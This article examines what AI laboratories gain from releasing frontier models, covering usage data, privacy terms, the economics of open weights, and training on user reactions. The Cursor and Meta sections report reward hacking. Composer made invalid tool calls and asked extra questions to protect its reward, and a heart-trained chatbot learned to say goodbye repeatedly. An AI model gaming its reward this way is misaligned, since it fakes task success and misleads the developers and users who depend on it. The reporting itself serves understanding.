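# What AI laboratories gain from releasing frontier models besides revenue: user data, failure reports, recruiting and investor confidence

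## Why would a laboratory release its best model at all?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. The few companies that build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are called laboratories because they do research as well as sell products. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, laboratories have usually offered their new models to the public eventually. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

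A laboratory does not have to release its best model. A model that writes software and analyses experiments is useful to the company that built it, most of all for building the next model, so the company could keep its strongest model for its own researchers and sell a weaker one. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), which relays reporting by the American outlet Axios from more than two dozen sources, describes a similar debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI by November 2026. People at the two companies were discussing whether to reserve the most capable models for internal use, or to open them only for particular purposes such as enterprise work and mathematics, because some unreleased models had proved hard to control in tests. Neither company had formally decided to stop releasing models, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model in-house does not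 make it safe. Whatever its reason, a laboratory that withholds a model gives up much the same things. It loses sales, along with benefits that are harder to value in money: records of how people use the model, the failures they find, the attention of researchers the company would like to hire, and a product that investors can try for themselves.

### From internal use to open weights

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary on the European Union's AI law, describes internal deployment as a provider developing a model and making it available inside its own organization. This can be temporary or last for the model's whole life. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and Anthropic's staff worked with versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 before those models came out. Public models thus commonly go through a period of internal deployment,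 and the question is often how long it should last. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced future systems to be used first inside the companies that develop them.

The internal version can also differ from the one customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal research system may run code on the company's servers and modify its production systems, which an outside chatbot cannot do.

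In a restricted release, the developer gives the model only to selected customers, testers or partners. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general use because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. About 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, got access through Project Glasswing, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*. Google also began with a restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon that autumn. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) reports that the first users were selected cybersecurity workers, and that paying customers would get access after the model passed further safety tests.

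Public release means that anyone who signs up or pays can use the model, while the developer runs it on its own or rented servers and so can record what people ask, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. The line between public and restricted release has blurred. Xataka notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards in biology, cybersecurity and AI development. Whether Anthropic's "best model" is public therefore depends on whether the phrase refers to the underlying model or to everything it can do.

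In open-weight release, the fullest form of release, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and others can run copies on their own machines. They still need the hardware to do so, which is one reason *Beyond Release* (2025) separates the release of a model from practical access to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the developer cannot recall the copies, and that users can remove safeguards and use the model unmonitored. Without monitoring, the developer also learns little from what users do. Laboratories have been reluctant to publish the weights of their strongest models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* gives the example of OpenAI, which released the open-weight GPT-OSS only two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5. The benefits in dispute come mostly from public release.

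### How a laboratory makes a model

Pretraining is the first stage of training a model. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections whose strengths are called parameters, or weights. The developer feeds it an enormous quantity of text and has it predict each next fragment from the ones before. When a prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made it better. After enough repetitions the network can continue almost any kind of text, and to do that it must have learned a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the data, labour and computing power for a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer can pretrain a model without any customers because most of the text already exists.

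Reinforcement learning (RL) then shapes what the network does with its knowledge. The model produces answers, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score may come from people who compare answers, from a second model that imitates their judgements, or, for checkable tasks such as code that must pass tests, from a program. The model improves at whatever the scorer measures, which may not be what the developer wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing the intended work. OpenAI used RL to train o1, a "reasoning model" that writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. *Scaling inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports from OpenAI's figures that each tenfold increase in the computing power o1 used while answering raised its accuracy on a mathematics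 competition by about the same number of points.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The new model learns to reproduce the other's answers, sometimes with the reasoning that led to them, and can gain much of its ability at a fraction of the running cost. Laboratories distill their own models, so a company can profit from a large model without selling it. Competitors can also distill a public model by collecting its answers. In autumn 2026 OpenAI broke up a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of its models and attributed the campaign partly to people linked to the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. Xataka concludes that restricted access protects a competitive lead as well as the public.

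### Gwern's case for withholding

In January 2025, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, set out the argument for keeping models in-house in a comment under *Scaling inference*. Gwern wrote that much of the point of a model like o1 is "not to deploy it ...". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the comment's central lines on his blog on 16 January.

Suppose o1 works on a hard problem for a long time, goes down several dead ends and finally reaches the right answer. The laboratory can delete the dead ends and train the successor on the clean path. The successor then reaches the answer by something like intuition, without the long search. Gwern cited a point often made by Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, that a network that searches even briefly can match one hundreds or thousands of times larger. The problems it solves are then rather like training data from a future model. Longer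 search with the same model soon yields little more, but by then the laboratory has the data to train a better model, which can start its own search from a higher level.

Customers compete with this process for computing power. *Scaling inference* put the cost of o3, o1's successor, at about $3,000 for a single puzzle at its highest setting, and expected frontier models to cost about a thousand times more to deploy than people had assumed. Gwern took that as a reason not to deploy them at all. A laboratory could keep training and distilling until a superior model cost a hundred times the old price to run, then ten times, then no more than before. Outsiders might never see the models in between, just as Go players never saw the half-trained versions of AlphaZero, which mastered Go by playing against itself. The timing also helped his case, because moving a little computing power from customers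 to training could then improve a model a lot. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in early 2025 that raising RL spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, in a passage that Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* discusses.

Gwern said he was mildly surprised that OpenAI had bothered to release o1-pro, the expensive version of o1. He doubted that it brought in much training data, because OpenAI did not train on business users' sessions unless they opted in, and he could not tell whether it trained on o1-pro sessions at all. He thought Anthropic had done the more natural thing, keeping a large Claude model private and distilling it into a smaller one to sell. This was his inference, as Anthropic had not published those decisions.

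He had substantial caveats. He did not believe that OpenAI had built a human-level general intelligence or was about to, and said he was trying to work out what its staff believed. o1-style training might raise benchmark scores once, with progress then returning to normal, unless skill on checkable problems carried over to very different ones. Go has rules that determine who won, and AlphaZero could not cheat them, but most tasks have no such rules. Even in mathematics, a program can check that a proof is valid but not whether the theorem was worth proving. He also did not think the method would stay secret. Another commenter, utilistrutil, asked whether there was evidence that OpenAI cleaned up transcripts in this way, since a student model may fail to learn from reasoning that someone has reordered or reduced to its successful parts. Public comparisons between models cannot settle the question,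 because the base model, the later training and the test conditions tend to change together between generations.

### What the other commenters answered

A commenter named Siebe replied that Gwern had left out some benefits of deployment. Real use gives a lot of feedback on a model's strengths and weaknesses and on jailbreaks, prompts that get past its safeguards, and it generates publicity that attracts investors. Dentosal added that a training loop needs problems to solve and confirmation that a solution worked, and that users supply both. Gwern's argument is weakest here. LGS had already pressed him on where the questions and correct answers would come from once a task was no longer checkable, and suspected that human experts were writing them.

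Commenters in the thread disagreed about o1-pro. One, lepowski, suggested that releasing it might generate better training data than a model can produce for itself, since OpenAI has a massive number of chat transcripts, though messy ones. Another was fairly sure that OpenAI was losing money on o1-pro and offered it only to gather data. This commenter noted that o1-pro was missing from the team plan, whose customers had a guarantee that OpenAI would not train on their data. The omission is suggestive at best, because OpenAI could have had other reasons to leave an expensive model out of a plan.

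A laboratory may not need a public release to get these benefits. Nathan Helm-Burger suggested, mostly as a joke, that it could invite scientists to "safety test" the model under strict secrecy. Thane Ruthenis answered that it could just hire them, as laboratories already hire experts to write benchmark questions. Helm-Burger agreed, but maintained that a larger and more varied crowd will find strange failures that the developer would never have thought to look for. Another contribution pointed to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems funded by OpenAI, as a sign that some experts might not accept such work even if paid. Several of the mathematicians who took part said they would have had second thoughts had they known about OpenAI's funding.

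Nobody in this exchange had measured anything, so the replies show only that the benefits are plausible. OpenAI has argued for deployment, calling learning from real-world use "a critical component of creating and releasing increasingly safe AI systems over time" in a comment to a US government agency on open model weights. But OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has an interest in saying this, and a claim about safety is weak evidence of how fast the next model improves.

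The contest for computing power, however, has turned out to be real, though not quite in the form Gwern described. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) argues that scarcity probably influenced the decision to restrict Mythos. In the preceding weeks, OpenAI had closed its video generator Sora, saying it needed the chips for coding and enterprise work and for an unreleased model. Anthropic had stopped its subscribers from running certain outside agent software on their plans. The article infers that laboratories were directing scarce capacity towards their most valuable enterprise customers. If so, some customers lost capacity to other customers, not only to research. The inference rests largely on timing, and Anthropic's stated reason for restricting Mythos was cybersecurity.

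The thread only touched on how release helps other developers. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay, favours early release but calls this plausibly the biggest downside, because other developers can use a public model to automate their own research, or distil it. Its author also guesses that a restricted release misses most of the benefits of a public one. But those benefits are chiefly society's, such as wider awareness of what AI can do and less concentration of power, so the balance of benefits and downsides may be different for the laboratory itself.

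### Five benefits and a test for each

Besides revenue, a laboratory might gain five things from releasing its best model. Usage data (prompts, outputs, tool actions and user reactions) shows what people want from a model. Failure reports reveal errors and jailbreaks that the developer's own tests missed. User reactions can also serve as a reward signal for RL, particularly on tasks that no program can check. A model that is widely used in the field may help the company hire researchers. Investors and partners can judge a public product for themselves instead of having to trust a private demonstration staged by the company.

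Any of these benefits can justify releasing the best model only if it meets three conditions. First, it has to be large enough to matter beside the computing power that release uses and the lead over competitors that it gives up. Second, it has to depend on the best model being public. If an older model, fifty partners or a few hundred paid testers would bring in the same data, the laboratory has a reason to release something, but not its frontier model. Third, the benefit has to last under automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of developing new ones. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that the advantage of keeping a system internal grows as the system becomes able to speed up research. The benefits of release would then have to outweigh that growing advantage, and some might also shrink, for instance if models learn to write and grade the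 problems that users now bring to them.

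## What data does public use produce, and how much of it may be used for training?

Usage data comes first among the benefits of release because failure reports and reward signals come largely from the same records. The developer of a public model could record everything that passes through its servers, but contracts, account settings and privacy law limit what it may keep and what it may train on. These limits are much stricter for a bank's work than for a student's chat.

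### What the records contain

The simplest record is the prompt. A large collection of prompts shows the developer what people want from a model, in which languages and in how much detail. The developer can then see which tasks its own tests leave out. Prompts alone don't show whether the model did well, but the developer can still train the model on them if it has another way to score the answers.

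A full transcript also includes the model's replies and whatever the user wrote next. If someone asks for a tax calculation and then points out that the allowance changed last year, the developer gets a realistic task, a specific error and its correction. According to Anthropic's help page *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use the entire conversation, including data from its Chrome browser extension, when a consumer has agreed to training.

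Tool and code traces come from agents, which are models that carry out tasks by opening files, running commands and reading the results. A trace can show at which step a long task went wrong. It may also include test results, so the developer can see whether the code worked without relying on anyone's opinion. But traces are often incomplete. Anthropic leaves the raw content of connectors, the links between Claude and services such as Google Drive, out of its training data unless the user copies it into the conversation. If Claude summarises a contract stored in Drive, the training team may get the summary without the contract and be unable to check whether the summary was right.

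Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user states, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Implicit feedback is what the AI developer infers from behaviour, for example when a programmer keeps code the model wrote, deletes it or asks again. Implicit feedback requires no extra effort from the user, so there is more of it, but it is harder to interpret. A programmer may delete correct code because the plan changed, or keep faulty code because nobody tested it. Turning either kind of feedback into a reward for training is also difficult.

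Operating data includes latency (how long the user waits), request volume and error rates. It helps the developer plan capacity and find faults in the service. But JetBrains, which makes programming tools, says in its data policy that anonymous telemetry shows how people use features, not how the AI behaves on real tasks. To learn that, JetBrains wants edit histories, prompts and responses, which are also the records customers are most reluctant to share.

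### Consumer accounts

Laboratories have the most freedom to train on what individuals type into consumer products. OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. Opting out applies only to new conversations. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, an option users can select for individual conversations.

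Until it changed its terms in August 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users had opted in, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* by Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks the terms of online services. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users on the Free, Pro and Max plans until 8 October to decide whether to allow training. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic keeps users' data for five years if they agree and 30 days if they refuse. The new rules cover only chats and coding sessions that users start or resume after accepting them.

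Anthropic presents this as giving users a choice, while Open Terms Archive calls it a move to opt-out consent, because Anthropic may train on users' data unless they disable the setting. Both descriptions are fair, but the default probably affects the amount of data more than the existence of a choice does, since many people never change their settings.

The change also covered Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, when people use it from a consumer account. Anthropic can therefore train on the sessions of a professional programmer who pays for a personal Max subscription, if the setting allows it. These may well be the most valuable records that the new terms made available, because long coding sessions contain many steps, often include a test result, and involve much harder tasks than most chats.

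Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists two revisions in the first seven months of 2026. The January revision was minor, and the July revision added details about multi-step tasks, connected apps, identity checks and research studies while still letting users control whether their data is used for training. ConductAtlas, another service that monitors such documents, detected a further version effective on 10 September and still describes an opt-out in the account settings. Even if a user opts out, Anthropic may use conversations that its systems flag for safety review to improve its detection of misuse, including by training models for its safeguards team.

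When programmers use a laboratory's model through another company's coding tool, the laboratory may receive only part of the record, and so gets less data than it would from the same use in its own app. Cursor, a code editor, offers models from several laboratories. Under its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, a user who turns off "Privacy Mode" allows Cursor to store code, prompts and editor actions and to train its own models on them. ConductAtlas found the same wording in September 2026. The laboratory whose model the user selected may get the prompts and "limited telemetry", so Cursor can better see whether the programmer kept the code than the laboratory can. With Privacy Mode on, Cursor does not train on the data, and its agreements bar the model providers from storing it or training on it. Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and administrators can stop members from turning it off,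 according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. Zed, a competing editor, has zero-retention agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for the models it hosts.

### Business contracts and the strongest models

The default is reversed for business customers. As Gwern noted, OpenAI trains on their sessions only if they opt in. OpenAI applies the same rule to its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services".

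Customers can waive these protections. OpenAI invites API customers to share feedback, evaluation data or their ordinary traffic, which it uses to identify usage patterns, measure quality and inform later training. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, members of its Development Partner Program let the company train on what they submit. The commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company may also train on sessions that a business customer reports through the feedback button, so a business can share a particular failure while keeping the rest of its work out of training.

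Much of the most demanding work probably falls under these contracts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes consulting more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators treat as important to the global financial system. Many of these customers operate under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. An expert's day-long task tests a frontier model far better than a simple request does, but the expert's employer also has most reason to keep that kind of record private. The split of demanding work between consumer and business accounts is still a matter of inference, and Claude Code shows that it is not clear-cut.

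Anthropic required customers of Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, even if their existing agreements promised zero retention. It wanted to detect misuse spread over many sessions and accounts, which is impossible if the company discards each exchange at once. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reported Anthropic's assurance that it would use the stored data only for safety and would not train new Claude models on it. Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will.

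Customers objected even to having their data stored. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic changed its policy within three months, shortly after OpenAI announced a system for monitoring its frontier models without keeping customers' prompts. Anthropic's new system lets companies keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. As of November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days of retention as the default for its strongest models, including the new Fable 5.2, but eligible customers could have zero retention while they waited for Anthropic's new system. The laboratories are moving towards keeping less business data from their best models, and keeping it only to look for misuse.

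The developer still gets aggregate information. In an older contract for customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) reserved "usage data" such as the volume of requests, but not their content. If many customers move a workload from a small model to a large one, the small model was probably not good enough for it, and a sudden rise in repeated requests after an update suggests that something broke. The developer learns where to look for problems but not what the customers were trying to do, and it has no examples to train on.

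### Removing personal data and poor examples

A record that the developer may use still needs cleaning. Anthropic separates chats from the user's account identity before it uses them, and filters or obscures sensitive data, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. It also does not combine a user's button feedback with that user's other conversations. This protects the user, but it prevents the developer from seeing, for example, that someone who gave a thumbs-up on Monday came back on Tuesday because the solution had failed.

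Privacy law gives individuals some control over their data after it has been collected. Users can ask Anthropic for a copy of their personal data, object to its use or request its deletion, though the company cautions that these rights have limits and are complex to apply to a training dataset. For business customers, Anthropic is usually a "processor", which in law means that it handles personal data on behalf of the customer, the "controller", which decides what the data is for. JetBrains tells its users that it may keep using a model after deleting the data it was trained on.

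The developer then has to choose which conversations to train on. Millions of people ask nearly the same things, and a model learns little from another example of a task it already does reliably. Other conversations are hard but useless for training because the request is too vague or a necessary file is missing. In some, the user leaves without showing whether the answer helped.

### A worked example

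Suppose a laboratory handles one billion exchanges a day, each a single prompt and its response. Every percentage in this table is invented, because the terms of service do not disclose how many users opt out or how many exchanges are useful.

| Condition | Share that passes (invented) | Exchanges left per day |
|---|---:|---:|
| All exchanges | 100% | 1,000,000,000 |
| Made from a consumer account | 60% | 600,000,000 |
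| User allows training | 70% | 420,000,000 |
| Remains after deletions, private chats and removal of personal data | 90% | 378,000,000 |
| Hard enough to be instructive | 2% | 7,560,000 |
| Carries a usable reaction | 5% | 378,000 |

About one exchange in 2,600 remains. That is still nearly 138 million a year, far more than a team of paid experts could write. But the total depends heavily on the last two rows, which are the hardest to estimate. If only 0.5 percent of exchanges were instructive and 1 percent of those had a usable reaction, the laboratory would have 18,900 a day.

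In this example, permissions and privacy remove 62 percent of all exchanges, and the two tests of usefulness cut the remainder by a factor of a thousand. The business contracts can still matter a great deal, because business exchanges may be instructive more often than consumer ones. If 10 percent of business exchanges were instructive, against 2 percent of consumer ones, the 400 million business exchanges would include 40 million instructive ones, and the 600 million consumer exchanges only 12 million. The contracts would then cover 40 percent of the traffic but about 77 percent of the instructive exchanges. A laboratory's total number of users is therefore a poor measure of its training data.

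### What other forms of release send back

A restricted release such as that of Mythos produces far fewer exchanges than a public one, though they may be unusually difficult. Because the partners given access are mostly organizations, the laboratory would generally need their explicit permission to train on these exchanges. If the partners agree and the tasks are good, a restricted release can still be a better source of training data than a public one.

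Developers get the fewest usage logs from open-weight releases, since the prompts and answers stay with whoever runs the copy. A developer may still collect records from customers who use its own hosted version, which both Alibaba and DeepSeek offer for their models (Alibaba's are called Qwen). Otherwise it depends on outsiders choosing to publish bug reports, modified versions of the model, and the data and methods they used to adapt it.

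In *Competing for the Future of AI*, the economists Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to estimate what this kind of learning is worth. They collected data on 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI, covering July 2023 to October 2025. They counted how many outside developers built on each model every month, using data from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. They measured quality with a benchmark index, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They also scored each model's openness by averaging six items: its weights, licence, training data, architecture, and how freely others could adapt it and run it. All 95 models had public weights, so the study compares only degrees of openness.

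In their economic model, an owner first chooses how open to be, and outside developers then choose which model to build on. More openness can attract more developers, whose work helps the owner make a better successor. Leaving aside fixed differences between owners, the estimated equation for quality is roughly:

*next model's quality = 0.51 × current quality + 0.0005 × number of outside developers + 0.034 × logarithm of the next model's size + chance*

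A hundred more outside developers are thus associated with an increase of 0.05 in the next model's quality, about a fifth of the average quality in this part of the data. But the average model there had only about 24 such developers, and the estimate rests on 62 pairs of successive models and is significant only at the 10 percent level. The association could also arise because an owner that raises its budget attracts more developers and builds a better successor, without learning anything from those developers.

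To explain why firms open their models at all, Jamison and Yu assume that each owner increases openness until the cost of a little more equals the benefit:

*marginal cost = φ × developers gained now + ν × discounted value of the quality gained later*

The estimate of φ, the value of each additional developer today, is small and imprecise, while ν, which measures how much the owner values better models in the future, is clearly positive. The short-term benefits of openness are less than half its costs over the same period, so if the owners chose sensibly, later benefits must make up the difference. Of the four main owners, only Qwen had a clearly positive short-term value of its own.

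This is indirect evidence of learning. The researchers did not observe the costs of openness, or anyone at Meta using an outsider's data to improve its Llama models. They first set φ at 2.5 and looked for costs that would make the actual choices sensible on current benefits alone. They then held those costs fixed, estimated φ again and got 0.03. Repeating the procedure until the two values agreed was numerically unstable. Starting from 1 or 5 instead changed the size of the estimates greatly, although the long-term part remained larger. Since that part is whatever current benefits don't explain, it could also include motives that the model leaves out, such as a better reputation among researchers or a wish to weaken competitors that sell closed models.

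Jamison and Yu also estimate that additional openness attracts fewer developers as a model's quality rises, and drives them away above a quality score of about 0.43. The strongest model in their data scored 0.575. They suggest that large models are too expensive for many developers to run themselves, so openness is worth less to them. If laboratories learn only by attracting developers, as the paper assumes, a frontier laboratory would gain no knowledge from being more open and might lose some. Its competitors can also use whatever outsiders publish.

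## How does user feedback train a model, and how much does it help?

A laboratory that may train on a conversation still has to decide whether the model did well in it. For years laboratories took only the questions from their users and paid other people to judge the answers. For InstructGPT (2022), the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI took many of the prompts from API customers and had contractors rank the answers. It then trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict the rankings, and used that network's scores to train InstructGPT by reinforcement learning.

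Unlike contractors, who are paid to follow the laboratory's guidelines, users react for free and know whether an answer solved their actual problem. Several companies have therefore tried to use these reactions directly as the reward in training.

### The update rule

The simplest way to train on a reaction is the policy gradient. After each response, the training algorithm changes the model's weights by

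*Δθ = α · (R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)*

θ stands for all the weights and Δθ for the change to them. x is the prompt and everything that came before it, and y is the model's response. π(y | x) is the probability that the model responds to x with y, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. R is the reward, and the baseline b is usually the average reward. The learning rate α is a small number that keeps each step short.

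Suppose a coding assistant gets a reward of 1 when the user keeps an edit and 0 when the user deletes it, and users keep 80 percent of edits. With a baseline of 0.8, a kept edit counts for +0.2 and a deleted one for −0.8. A deletion pushes the model four times as hard as an acceptance, but acceptances are four times as common. If kept and deleted edits were alike, the pushes would cancel out over many sessions. When they differ, the net push is toward whatever the kept edits have in common and the deleted ones lack.

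That may have little to do with quality, because edits to an easy project survive more often than edits to a hard one. In a simulation, the developer can correct for this by running the model on the same task 16 or 128 times and using the average result as the baseline. A real user sends the request once and sees one response, as Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the computing company Fireworks points out in the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. One response doesn't show whether the task was hard or the answer was bad, so the algorithm needs many more responses.

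RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reproduction of the method behind Tab, Cursor's code-completion model. In this method, a suggestion earns a reward if the programmer presses the Tab key, but not if they do something else or wait ten seconds. The usual RL algorithm compares several answers to one prompt. Here each prompt had only one, so the team used a simpler algorithm with noisier estimates and a cap on the size of each update. RLinf also had too few real users, so another language model graded the completions instead. A small model's score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, slightly above that of a model about 20 times its size. The result shows that training on single responses can work when the grades are consistent, but programmers' reactions are often inconsistent.

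### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor does have the users. It first applied the method to Tab and then to Composer, its programming agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. The editor records how programmers respond to the current version of Composer, over billions of tokens (fragments of text, each about as long as a short word).
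2. Cursor's software converts these reactions into rewards.
3. The training system works out how to adjust all of the weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to catch anything that has become worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor puts the new version in front of users, and the cycle starts again.

Most of Composer's training still takes place in simulated coding environments. Cursor adds live feedback because it can simulate a programmer's computer much more accurately than a programmer's behavior.

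The cycle has to be short because the update rule assumes the responses came from the version in training. Suppose Composer asks too few questions before it edits, and users react better when it asks more. After one update it asks more. Records from before the update still favour more questions, so further training on them would make the model ask more than users want. Jackson and colleagues mention this danger of over-optimising, and say the signal is noisy and needs very large batches even when the data is fresh.

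A standard correction for old data weights each response by its probability under the new version of the model divided by its probability under the old one. This works poorly for long responses because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new version makes each token just 1 percent more likely, a response of 1,000 tokens gets a weight of about 21,000, and a few such responses would outweigh all the others. Training methods therefore cap the ratio, which introduces other errors. This gives laboratories a technical reason to release the model they want to improve, since reactions to an older, weaker model are a poor substitute in this kind of training.

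### Two ways to earn the reward without the work

Composer has to call tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, and Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this gave it a higher average reward. If success earns +1 and failure −1, attempting a task with a 30 percent chance of success earns −0.4 on average, while a discarded example earns 0. Cursor solved the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

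A subtler problem came from the part of the reward that depended on Composer's edits. Composer could lose reward for a risky edit but not for asking a clarifying question instead, so it asked more questions and edited less. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did nothing to discourage it from asking too often. Cursor noticed the decline in editing and changed the reward function. Otherwise, the rate of editing would have collapsed.

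Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users than in simulation but also harder to get away with, because people with work to do will not tolerate it. They correctly note that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition, but both of these hacks occurred because it did not. Cursor's staff spotted the decline in editing by monitoring the model, so users' reactions alone do not seem to have corrected it.

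### How many sessions does it take?

Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, randomly assigning users to the old or the new version. With the new version, edits persisted in the code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and latency fell by 10.3 percent.

Cursor chose which measures to publish, and its short report leaves out the number of users, the length of the test, the starting rates and the margins of error. Cursor also does not specify whether 2.28 percent is a relative change or one in percentage points. The drop in latency makes the other two numbers harder to interpret, because a faster assistant may annoy people less even if its code is no better.

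It is possible to work out how large such a test would have to be. Suppose users normally keep 80 percent of edits and the gain is relative, so that the share rises to about 81.8 percent. Two groups of *n* sessions will differ by chance, typically by √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of edits kept. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference *d* at the usual 5 percent significance level, *d* must be about 2.8 times that amount. Solving for *n* gives a rule of thumb:

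*n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / d²*

With p = 0.8 and d = 0.01824, each group needs about 7,700 sessions. (A more exact formula gives about 7,300.) Detecting a gain of 0.1 percentage points would require about 2.6 million sessions per group, because an effect 18 times smaller requires more than 300 times as much data. Real tests need more sessions than these estimates, because sessions by the same programmer resemble each other.

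A company with 1,000 engineers, each running five sessions a day, could complete the smaller test on its own staff in just over three days, but the larger one would take almost three years. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes a test of this kind that Google ran internally in September 2025, a blind, randomised trial comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with a version fine-tuned for Google's engineers. The fine-tuned version took 23 percent fewer iterations per turn, a difference large enough for Google to detect without public users, and some engineers looked for workarounds to get it back.

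A company needs mass use to detect small gains or gains in rare situations. If one session in 1,000 involves a particular old programming language, a test needs 7.7 million sessions per group to detect the 2.28 percent gain among that language's users. A hundred changes that each add 0.1 percentage point would together add ten points, but only a company with millions of sessions could tell which changes had worked.

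These numbers apply to measuring an improvement that the developer has already made. Finding an improvement through RL probably takes more reactions, because each one rates only the whole response as good or bad and does not identify the line of code that caused the problem.

Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that Cursor could not use live feedback to create a model from scratch, because people would not use a bad model and so would give no feedback. Composer 2 began as Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model. Cursor trained it further on a large amount of code, then taught it reasoning and tool use through simulated RL before releasing it to users. Cassano called training on live reactions "pretty inefficient", partly because expensive chips sit idle while the system waits for fresh responses, and Dzhulgakov compared it to the cherry on top of the cake. Cassano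 hopes it will contribute more in the future. As agents take on longer tasks, Cursor expects to get feedback less often but to learn more from it, since users will be judging a finished piece of work.

### Training on hearts

Meta has published much more detail. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the heart emoji that people can attach to a response from the Meta AI chatbot. They chose it partly because users who gave more hearts were more likely to keep using the chatbot. When the share of responses with a heart was ten percentage points higher on a user's first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. The same increase in thumbs-ups was associated with 5 percent higher odds.

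Users give a heart to only about one response in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how likely a response is to get a heart, using a million examples that deliberately included 100,000 with hearts. At the normal rate, collecting that many hearts takes about 100 million responses, more than a few thousand testers could have supplied.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three got the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28 percent. The 9.7 percent gain is barely distinguishable from chance, with a 95 percent confidence interval from below 1 percent to almost 19 percent. By the rule of thumb above, reliably detecting such a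 small gain in such a rare reaction would take about 1.7 million prompts per group.

Users liked the new versions more, mainly because their tone was warmer. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Helpfulness, as scored by a reward model trained on expert judgements, fell by 4 percent with the smaller weight and 16 percent with the larger. Han and colleagues write in their summary that the model maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with the 16 percent drop. They also found that their heart predictor was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers.

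People often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average response to get one. The two trained models learned this pattern, and the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.0 percent in one and 2.8 percent in the other. Both also asked only about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish.

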